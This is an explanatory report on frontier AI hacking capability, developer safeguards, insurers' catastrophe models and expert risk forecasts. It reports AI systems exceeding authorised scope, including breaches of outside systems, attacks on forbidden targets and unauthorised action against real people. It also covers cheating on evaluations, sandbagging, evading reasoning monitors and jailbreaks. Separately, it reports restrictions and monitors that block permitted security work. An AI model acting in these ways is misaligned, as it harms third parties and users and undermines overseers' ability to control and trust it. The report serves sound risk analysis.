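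A misconfigured router accidentally helped the models by letting them reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways the test network differed from a real company's. AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections, the latest security updates were missing, the network had no cloud services or real users, and nobody was watching for intruders.

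### What happened when Astra crossed a threshold

OpenAI's highest capability threshold for hacking is called Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Under the company's rule, such a model needs stronger safeguards, both during development and before release.

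OpenAI first applied the rule before it was sure that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule this out. It also paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it found and used two unknown flaws during the test. Experts then had it attack a browser and an operating system, both well protected. It took control of a computer through the browser,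 and in the operating system it gave an ordinary user's account full control.

One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to make a judgement. Outside tests left room for doubt. In one attack described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, the testers had turned off a browser protection that a real attacker would also have to defeat. Even the later GPT-6.2 Astra solved none of Irregular's 15 hardest challenges, and no model broke into a fully protected target, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI took the more cautious reading. A developer that waited for proof on many real systems would get it only after the model had become dangerous.

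OpenAI made Astra generally available despite its Critical rating, but limited its most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that the company considers risky. Automatic monitors watch the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

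A new AI model can be more capable than its predecessor while its default restrictions let users do less with it, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. In an OpenAI test on recent browser flaws, it succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI tightened the default restrictions so much that the new model is less helpful with permitted security work than the old one, Infobae reports.

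### Pauses and shelved releases

OpenAI also delayed some work altogether in 2026, though not always because of a capability test.

| When | What prompted the decision | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| August | Its agents' breach of Hugging Face, and early evidence about Astra | Paused some training for two weeks and held back larger training runs for longer |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not stay within its authorised scope as well as the company wanted | Shelved the model |
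| Autumn | Incidents in which models under development reached outside systems | Briefly paused training of its most capable models, then resumed without internet access |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the breach and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the August measures. The company restarted its large training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the other two decisions.

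GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a model kept off the market because of an assessment, and the reason was its behaviour. Withholding it makes sense if safeguards can contain a capable model that stays within its instructions but not one that ignores them. A list of capability thresholds therefore leaves out one of the main reasons a company may need to withhold a model.

Companies can also change their own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful one. But the new policy lets Anthropic continue when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

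### Why a high score can overstate the danger

Zero Energy did not test whether a model could get into the network or avoid the people defending it, and a real attacker would have to do both. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a security team has a 10% chance of noticing an intruder each hour. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, which would give the team a 99% chance of noticing it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would give the team an 80% chance, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which would give them a 43% chance. Both models have a perfect success rate in the test, but the newer one would be far more dangerous against this team.

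Detecting an intruder helps only if someone responds, so a company whose security staff go home on Friday evening might give even the slower model enough time.

*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), an independent test on simulated networks with some defences, found that leading systems could get past some protective software but were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". The systems missed hidden weaknesses, struggled with long attacks and left warning signs that defenders could use. These results predate Astra, so they are better evidence that defences matter than that today's models would fail.

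Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the Zero Energy results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies on their own. Many real networks are less secure than the simulated one.

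Models can also get high scores by cheating. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. For example, a model that finds the hidden code in a badly protected test file gets full marks for an attack it never carried out. Testers therefore have to read the records of a run as well as its score.

### Why a low score can understate it

A model's score depends on how much work the testers let it do. They usually limit the number of *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons, which keeps the results comparable over time but lowers them. In The Last Ones the limit was up to 100 million, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, so a criminal with more money could let it continue.

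Testers also have to find the instructions and software that bring out a model's full ability, a process researchers call *elicitation*. AISI measured time horizons with a simple set-up and expects better software to raise the scores. It describes the Astra results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

None of these ranges measures what a model adds to a skilled team. A person could get the model past a step where it always fails, or choose a target that suits it. Suppose a model always completes nine of an attack's ten steps but never the tenth. It would finish no attacks, but an expert who could do the missing step in an hour would have a nearly complete attack. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker.

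Models may also recognise when they are being tested. A model could then hold back abilities that would lead its developer to restrict it, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or behave better than it would elsewhere. OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that test awareness could hide dangerous biological abilities as well as bad behaviour. OpenAI's finding doesn't show that the model held anything back, but it makes reassuring test results weaker evidence of safety.

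Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in one test and worse in another. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face breach, and set up decoy targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best follows its developer's intentions. Four weeks later, AISI published the simulation described earlier, in which Astra attacked forbidden targets more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The situations were different, so both results can be correct. OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to respect security restrictions, and that training may have worked better in situations that resembled the breach.

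### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, with evidence for each part. For a weak model, the developer can simply argue that it can't do serious harm even if someone tries to make it. That argument isn't available for a model at the Critical level, so the developer has to show that safeguards will stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI's published reasoning about Astra covers both.

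OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Closing the account after three attempts would reduce that to 23%, but the attacker could open another account. Developers therefore also need other safeguards, such as software that checks conversations and staff who investigate suspicious accounts.

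These layers protect less if they share a weakness. If the model lets through 8.5% of harmful requests and separate software misses 10% of those, only 0.85% get past both. But if the same disguised wording fools both, the figure stays close to 8.5%. Testers therefore have to attack the whole system as well as each layer.

The AI Security Institute found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). But the time needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that works on many kinds of request, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, which deters casual users much more than states.

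A safety case can also stop being valid when a new model is released. Early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI had to adjust the model's refusals again. The new model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, according to thezvi. OpenAI relies on such monitors to catch unauthorised actions, so this weakens the second part of the argument even though the monitors haven't changed.

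A developer's safety case doesn't cover open-weight models that others release. In 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The NCSC expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in hacking ability. If they do, OpenAI's restrictions will have given defenders several months to prepare.

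### Who checks the developer

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough. Outside groups checked parts of this work. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and AISI's results became public two weeks later.

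Those results support OpenAI's Critical rating, as CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* notes. But they aren't evidence for its decision to release the model, because AISI ran the tests with the safeguards against hacking switched off (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). To assess that decision, an outsider would also have to test the safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers have a financial interest in that judgment, since every week of delay costs them sales.

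Outside testing can also be dangerous. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since strengthened the security of its testing systems. An institute that tests whether a model can escape control needs to contain the model at least as well as its developer does.

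## What do past losses and insurers' models say about the worst cases?

To set a price, insurers need an estimate of losses in dollars, which tests of AI systems don't provide. They usually start from what similar events have cost. For cyberattacks and software failures, the useful record covers less than 30 years and contains nothing close to a trillion-dollar disaster. Some researchers find that reassuring, but others think the record is too short to conclude much from.

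### Counting catastrophes since 1998

A *base rate* is how often something has happened in a defined group of past cases, called the *reference class*. If 5 of 100 similar dams failed over 50 years, the base rate is one failure per 1,000 dam-years.

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) identifies 24 cyber catastrophes between 1998 and 2024, defined as events that hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Together they cost about $356 billion. The table shows the four largest and three recent ones.

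| Event | Year | Loss at the time | Loss in 2025 dollars | Range of published estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | $37 billion | $73 billion | $30–37 billion |
| MyDoom | 2004 | $38 billion | $73 billion | $4–38.5 billion |
| Klez | 2001 | $18.9 billion | $40 billion | $9–20 billion |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | $15 billion | $32 billion | $8–15 billion |
| NotPetya | 2017 | $10 billion | $13 billion | $3–57 billion |
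| WannaCry | 2017 | $4 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| CrowdStrike | 2024 | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion | $1–5.4 billion |

The first four were programs that spread from computer to computer by email. NotPetya started in Ukraine, in an update to tax software, and spread by itself to at least 65 countries. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion. Damage inside Ukraine was only about $560 million, according to The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, so most of the cost fell on firms elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations lists losses of up to $300 million at the shipping company Maersk, $300 million at FedEx, about $150 million at the food company Mondelez and $68 million at the software firm Nuance. These four companies' losses add up to about 8% of the total.

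The CrowdStrike outage was not caused by an attack. Two analytics firms gave very different estimates of its cost. Johansmeyer rejected the higher one, $5.4 billion from Parametrix, because it conflicted with insurers' estimates of their own losses. Accepting it would have tripled his figure for the loss.

Much of the other data is worse. Many of the figures come from popular lists of "worst computer viruses" that copy one another. For one 1998 virus, the only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion", and Johansmeyer picked $1 billion, which he calls guesswork. Losses from SoBig and MyDoom make up 41% of the total, and he chose both figures largely because they matched estimates by Mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear.

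### How the choice of events changes the rate

The same list can support very different base rates.

| Reference class | Events | Years covered | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 catastrophes | 24 | 27 | 1.1 years |
| At least $10 billion | 10 | 27 | 2.7 years |
| At least $10 billion, since 2009 | 1 | 16 | 16 years |
| At least 0.2% of GDP | 2 | 27 | 13.5 years |
| At least $100 billion | 0 | 27 | Unknown |

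The GDP threshold comes from a group of insurance scholars and would be about $60 billion in today's American economy. The Loop reports that only SoBig and MyDoom reached it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* attributes a stricter standard to Lewis, which requires mass injury or physical damage. Few, if any, of the 24 events would meet it. Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* gives a total of $40 billion over 26 years, which may be the relevant figure for someone worried about hostile governments.

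The record of past losses also depends on which events are excluded. Johansmeyer leaves out attacks on a single victim, so his list wouldn't include the $6.3 billion Binance theft, although it cost more than most of the events he counts. Microsoft's November 2026 outage would probably qualify, and at an estimated $7 billion it would be the largest event since NotPetya.

An analyst interested in AI might want a class that contains only catastrophes AI helped to cause, but none of the 24 is known to belong in it. A broader class has more data, but using it means assuming that an attack using AI agents in 2027 will behave like an email virus from 2003. There is no neutral way to choose a class, so it helps to compute the rate for several and see how much the results differ.

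### Does a mild record mean a low risk?

Johansmeyer thinks people have exaggerated the danger of cyber catastrophes. In his data, 82% of the losses came before 2005, and no event since 2009 has reached the average loss of $14.8 billion. He compares the 27-year total with natural disasters, which cost $320 billion in 2024 alone. Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) puts that year's natural catastrophes at $635.8 billion, which would make cyber losses even smaller by comparison. Economies regularly absorb losses of this size, so he recommends spending more on recovery and less on trying to prevent every attack. He accepts that a far worse event remains possible.

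Twenty-seven years is a short record. If the chance of a $100 billion cyber catastrophe were 10% every year, there would still be a 6% chance of getting through 27 years without one. The record therefore makes an annual risk much above 10% hard to believe, but we can't use it to tell whether the risk is 5% or 0.05%.

The early viruses spread through millions of poorly protected computers, but better software has since closed off much of that route. Four of the seven events since 2009 happened in 2023 and 2024. All four reached their victims through a supplier that many organisations shared, and together they cost only about $5 billion. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* treats them as a sign that catastrophes are becoming more frequent, though still manageable.

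However, the argument that technology has changed weakens the old evidence but doesn't show that the risk is high, and defenders have new tools as well. Anyone who sets past losses aside for this reason still needs another way to estimate the chance of a loss larger than any so far.

### The mathematics of the largest losses

One way is to look at how quickly losses become rarer as they get bigger, and to extend that pattern beyond the largest one seen. Adult heights have a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, but losses often have a heavy one. A common model is the *Pareto distribution*:

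P(loss > x) = (θ / x)^α

Here θ is the smallest loss that counts, and α (alpha) sets how quickly larger losses become less likely. The chance of exceeding a given loss is proportional to that loss raised to the power −α, so the chance of exceeding $100 billion is 100^α times smaller than the chance of exceeding $1 billion.

Johansmeyer's list has 22 events of at least $1 billion, or one every 15 months. Six of them happened in the 16 years from 2009, or one every 32 months. The table extrapolates both rates to $100 billion events.

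| α | Fall in the chance, from $1 billion to $100 billion | Average gap between $100 billion events, using 1998–2024 | Same, using 2009–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16-fold | 19 years | 42 years |
| 1 | 100-fold | 120 years | 270 years |
| 1.5 | 1,000-fold | 1,200 years | 2,700 years |

The choice of which years to count affects the gap much less than the shape of the tail does. Changing the period roughly doubles the gap, while changing α from 0.6 to 1.5 multiplies it by 63.

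Studies of cyber losses mostly find a very heavy tail. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, cite two that estimate α at between 0.6 and 0.7, about the same as for nuclear accidents. They also cite values below 1 for pandemic deaths. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and generally found α below 1 across industries and incident types. Fitting the formula to Johansmeyer's 24 figures gives about 0.5, but those figures are too rough to give a precise value.

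These values may not apply to the largest catastrophes. Chen and Wang list the cyber figure under companies' operational losses, and losses at a single firm may follow a different pattern from losses in an event that hits thousands of firms. Johansmeyer's data offer a weak check. If α were 0.6, we would expect one or two of the 22 events above $1 billion to have exceeded $100 billion. None did, but that would happen about 24% of the time even if α were 0.6, so that value remains quite possible.

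When α is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average. With an α of 0.6, a loss ten times as large is only four times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds more to the average than the one before. Real losses can't be infinite, and modellers often cut the tail off at some level or thin it out, as *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) describes. The average then depends largely on where they cut it. For events of at least $1 billion with an α of 0.6, the average is $14 billion with losses capped at $100 billion, $38 billion with a cap of $1 trillion and $98 billion with a cap of $10 trillion. With an α of 1.5, the average stays between $2.8 billion and $3 billion under all three caps.

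This is a serious problem for insurers and for risk models that report an expected annual loss. A company that insures 100,000 houses against fire relies on the average claim becoming more stable as it adds customers. Chen and Wang warn that this doesn't happen when the average is infinite, because one new claim can exceed all the earlier ones combined. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* concludes that such losses could make cyber risk uninsurable.

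### How Lloyd's and Cambridge built a blackout

Insurers can also construct scenarios for events missing from the historical record. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical cyberattack that cuts off power to 93 million people in Washington, DC, and 15 American states, an area that includes New York City. As mentioned earlier, only about a tenth of the attackers' attempts succeed in this scenario.

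Specialists designed an attack, and reviewers from insurers, government and the power industry checked that it was plausible. In the scenario, the attackers infect more than 100 sites, but protective equipment stops them at 57% of these. They could still damage more than 70 generators, and they choose to damage 50. Half the power comes back within three days, while some areas wait up to two weeks.

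The researchers then estimated that broken equipment, lost sales and disrupted supply chains would cost $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Finally, they worked out who could claim on which policies and estimated that insurers would pay $21.4 billion, or $71.1 billion in the extreme version. According to Global Reinsurance's *Insurance claims could hit $71bn*, most of the claims would come from businesses insured against losing a supplier, in this case their electricity company.

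If half of the 93 million people in Lloyd's scenario lost power for three days and the rest for two weeks, the blackout would amount to about 790 million person-days. GovAI's later scenario involved a similar 700 million person-days, but GovAI estimated the damage at $100 billion, less than half of Lloyd's figure. Part of the gap may come from the supply-chain losses that Lloyd's counts outside the blacked-out area.

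There is much less evidence for the probability than for the cost. Lloyd's judged the attack to be within a 1-in-200-year *return period*, the benchmark for how bad a year insurers must be able to survive. That implies an annual chance of at least 0.5%. But no comparable attack had ever happened, and the same publication calls the scenario unlikely and says it is not a prediction. The scenario's outcome also depends on guesses about the defences. If protective equipment had worked at 90% of the infected sites, the attackers could have damaged only about 16 generators.

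Later scenarios cover other kinds of attack. The CyRiM research project described a ransomware attack that hits 600,000 businesses within 24 hours and costs almost $200 billion, according to the University of Delaware's *Concerted Global Cyber Attack Could Disrupt Global Economy*. In 2023 Lloyd's published a scenario in which an attack on the global financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years, 48 times the largest loss in Johansmeyer's data. Johansmeyer finds it hard to give such figures much credibility because the modellers had to extrapolate so far from so little data.

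None of these scenarios depends on AI. To adapt *Business Blackout*, an insurer would mostly have to change the assumed frequency of the attack, since 50 wrecked generators cost the same whether a person or an AI wrote the malicious program. If AI doubled the frequency from once in 200 years to once in 100, the expected annual loss would double from $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion. However, the frequency estimate had the least evidence behind it of any number in the scenario.

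### Exclusions and limits on cover

In *Business Blackout*, insurers pay only about 9% of the total loss. Many firms have no suitable cover, and Lloyd's warns that many more organisations expect their insurance to pay after a cyberattack than are likely to be covered.

An *exclusion* removes a cause of loss from a policy. After NotPetya, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck because they considered the attack an act of war, and New Jersey courts ruled against them. The Lloyd's market has since told its members that their standalone cyber policies must exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A long blackout caused by a hostile government could well fall under that exclusion. Insurers have started to treat AI similarly. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to write general liability policies with standard clauses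 that exclude harm from generative AI.

Older policies often don't mention AI. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital might claim under its cyber policy and its patients might sue the software company, whose liability insurer would have to pay. An insurer that sells both kinds of policy may not realise how much it could lose from one faulty model.

A policy's *limit* is the most it will pay. Suppose an insurer covers 20,000 firms for up to $5 million each. If 1% of them claim the full amount in a normal year, the insurer pays $1 billion. If all of them use the same AI system and one flaw disables it everywhere, the insurer could owe $100 billion. Lower limits reduce what the insurer could owe, but customers bear the rest of the loss.

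Policy limits and exclusions also distort the evidence. A $50 million loss under a $5 million policy may appear in the insurer's records as a $5 million claim, and an excluded loss may not appear at all. Estimating α from such records will make the tail look thinner than it is.

### Joining imagined disasters to underwriters' estimates

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) want to turn occasional insurance scenarios into a regular process for AI in *Dark Speculation*. They worry about what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far. They model their proposal on an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. The government describes a fictional attack in detail, such as a car bomb with radioactive material on a particular street corner in Atlanta, and asks insurers what they would have to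 pay.

In their version, one group writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, including the points at which somebody could have stopped it. A separate group of *underwriters*, the people who price insurance, then estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. An agency combines their figures with losses from real events, publishes the result and commissions another story. With invented numbers, the total after three stories might look like this:

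| Event | Average gap | Average loss | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outages of a kind already seen | 2 years | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Imagined attack on the grid | 500 years | $200 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Imagined failure of a payment system | 200 years | $60 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Imagined failure of hospital software | 50 years | $10 billion | $0.2 billion |

An analyst who uses only past events estimates $1 billion a year, while the new process gives $1.9 billion. Carpenter and colleagues also consider an analyst who has a one-in-three chance of taking each imagined danger into account. Her estimate averages $1.3 billion, still $0.6 billion short of the new process's figure.

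Carpenter and colleagues prove that such an analyst underestimates the risk, but they measure her error against the underwriters' estimate, since nobody knows the true risk. The proof therefore helps only if the underwriters are about right. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that imagined events allow no "reality check", and they assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. But underwriters who have read the same studies may all make the same mistake. If they all set the frequencies ten times too high, the imagined losses rise from $0.9 billion a year to $9 billion, and consulting more underwriters doesn't correct the error. SaferAI's experts disagreed most about the number of attackers and the damage, which are close to what these underwriters would have to estimate.

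The mathematics also assumes that every type of catastrophe has a finite average loss. If cyber losses have an α of 0.6 or 0.7, that assumption fails unless the losses have a cap, and the size of that cap would strongly affect the result.

Detailed scenarios are also hard to judge. A bomb on one named corner in Atlanta is extremely unlikely, so the underwriters have to decide which wider group of attacks the scenario represents. One underwriter may think of car bombs in Atlanta, and another of radioactive attacks anywhere in the country. If two scenarios represent overlapping groups, adding their risks together counts the overlap twice.

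The lack of data still limits this process, but it could be useful. The people who write the stories aren't the ones who estimate their probabilities, so a frightening story doesn't automatically get a high probability. Like the hospital's fault tree, a story can also show which safeguard would help most, even if its estimated probability is badly wrong.

Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to test the idea is to try it. An agency could start with smaller events that happen often enough to check underwriters' estimates. If underwriters gave 50 different outages a 10% chance each for the coming year, about five should occur, and 20 would show a serious error. Good results would be a reason to trust the same underwriters on somewhat larger events. They would be much weaker evidence about estimates for a once-in-500-years attack on the grid, because the underwriters would still have no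 past cases to learn from.

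## What do experts and forecasters expect, and how far can their numbers be trusted?

Researchers have no data on how often AI causes catastrophes, so they have asked for estimates from people who study AI and people with a good record of predicting other events. Two large surveys gave results that are hard to reconcile. In one, experts estimated a chance of more than 20% that a single kind of AI risk would cause over a million deaths within five years. In the other, the answers imply a chance of only about 16% that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths by 2031.

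### A Delphi study of 24 risks

In a *Delphi* study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study that MIT and the University of Queensland ran from September to November 2025. It had 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

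The panel considered 24 risks, ranging from unfair discrimination to AI-designed weapons. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Someone who saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm might put 5 points on negligible harm, 15 on minor, 40 on substantial, 30 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. The researchers then averaged the answers.

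On average, participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. They also answered assuming that both made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, 2025–2030 | 95% interval | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
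| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 10% or less |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deception, hacking and weapon design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI's own actions. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with practical efforts. The intervals show how much the averages might have varied with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't account for the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group.

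The drop from 21.5% to 12% doesn't measure what any particular policy would achieve. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the efforts in one sentence, and they acknowledge that participants may have imagined different policies.

### Forecasts of a smaller event

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces a panel of 339 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The institute also surveys members of the public and *superforecasters*, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked all three groups how likely it was that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

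Experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. For the experts, that implies a probability of about 16% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25) and 31% by 2035. These figures are rough because the medians for probability and timing may come from different people. They are fairly close to a constant risk of 4% a year, so the panel doesn't seem to expect a sudden jump in danger.

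Forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. This ranking reflects how likely each cause is to pass a low threshold, not how many people it might kill. An epidemic started by terrorists could be an unlikely way to reach 50 deaths and still account for most of the expected deaths.

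The same panel gave far lower probabilities for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years.

| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the same scenarios as in the cybercrime forecasts. The rapid scenario comes close to superintelligence, so the slow one is a better guide to the near-term dangers. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

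### Why the two studies disagree

| | MIT and Queensland | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 1 million | At least 50 |
| Money | $100 billion or more | $100 billion |
| Other harms that count | Eight more types, including loss of privacy and democracy | None |
| Does it have to be one event? | No | Yes |
| Reported figure | Mean | Median |
| Result | 21.5% by 2030 for the highest of 24 risks | About 16% by 2031 for all causes |

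Any disaster that kills a million people also kills at least 50, so if both studies had asked only about deaths from single events, the institute's figure would have to be the higher of the two. Its panel's answers also put rough limits on the chance of a million deaths by about 2030. It should be below 16% and above the 0.08% to 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities alone is above that 16% limit.

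Part of the explanation is that more types of harm could count as a catastrophe for the Delphi panel. MIT FutureTech told participants to go by the most severe type of harm, so each additional type could raise the probability of a catastrophe but not lower it.

Financial losses could also build up, since $100 billion over five years is only $20 billion a year. One participant wrote that AI financial scams "already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing.

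Whether fraud passes the threshold then depends largely on which losses people blame on AI. Five years of all the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would pass it, but five years of losses from complaints that mention AI come to only $4.5 billion. One participant asked whether to count total harm or only the harm beyond what would happen in a world without AI. Most participants clearly did not count all cybercrime, because they would then have rated a fraud catastrophe as almost certain, and no risk averaged more than 21.5%.

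A minority of experts can still shift the mean a lot. If eight experts out of ten say 5% and the other two say 90%, the mean is 22% and the median is 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that participants disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the typical participant may have given a much lower figure than the published mean.

The 24 risks also overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the attack could count under dangerous capabilities, under weapons, and perhaps under competition if a developer had rushed the release. Readers therefore can't combine the figures as if the risks were separate. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but if every catastrophe also fell under dangerous capabilities, the chance would be only 21.5%, the figure for that risk alone. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the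 combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

The surveys' timing doesn't explain the gap. The institute asked its question more than six months after the Delphi study ended, when AI systems were more capable, and still got the lower figure.

### Who answers these surveys

Saeri and colleagues could track 826 invitations to their Delphi survey, and 163 of those people (20%) completed it. Others joined through professional networks or by nominating themselves. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. If, for example, the invitees who answered put a risk at 20% on average and the other 80% would have said 5%, the average for everyone invited would be 8%, below the 10% line.

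Letting people choose which risks to rate could add to the problem, because people may specialize in dangers they already consider serious. Some groups were also small. Only 34 participants claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%. Just nine participants worked at leading AI companies, so the panel had few people with inside knowledge of unreleased models.

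The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers doesn't look uniformly alarmist. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the forecasts for rapid AI progress include a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Murphy and colleagues also found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

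But a median can hide a lot of disagreement. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Discussion doesn't necessarily reduce disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger tried to find out why. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, and neither had moved much towards the other.

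### Why rare events are hard to score

Organisers of forecasting competitions often grade forecasts with the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over a few hundred ordinary questions, good forecasters get clearly better scores than bad ones.

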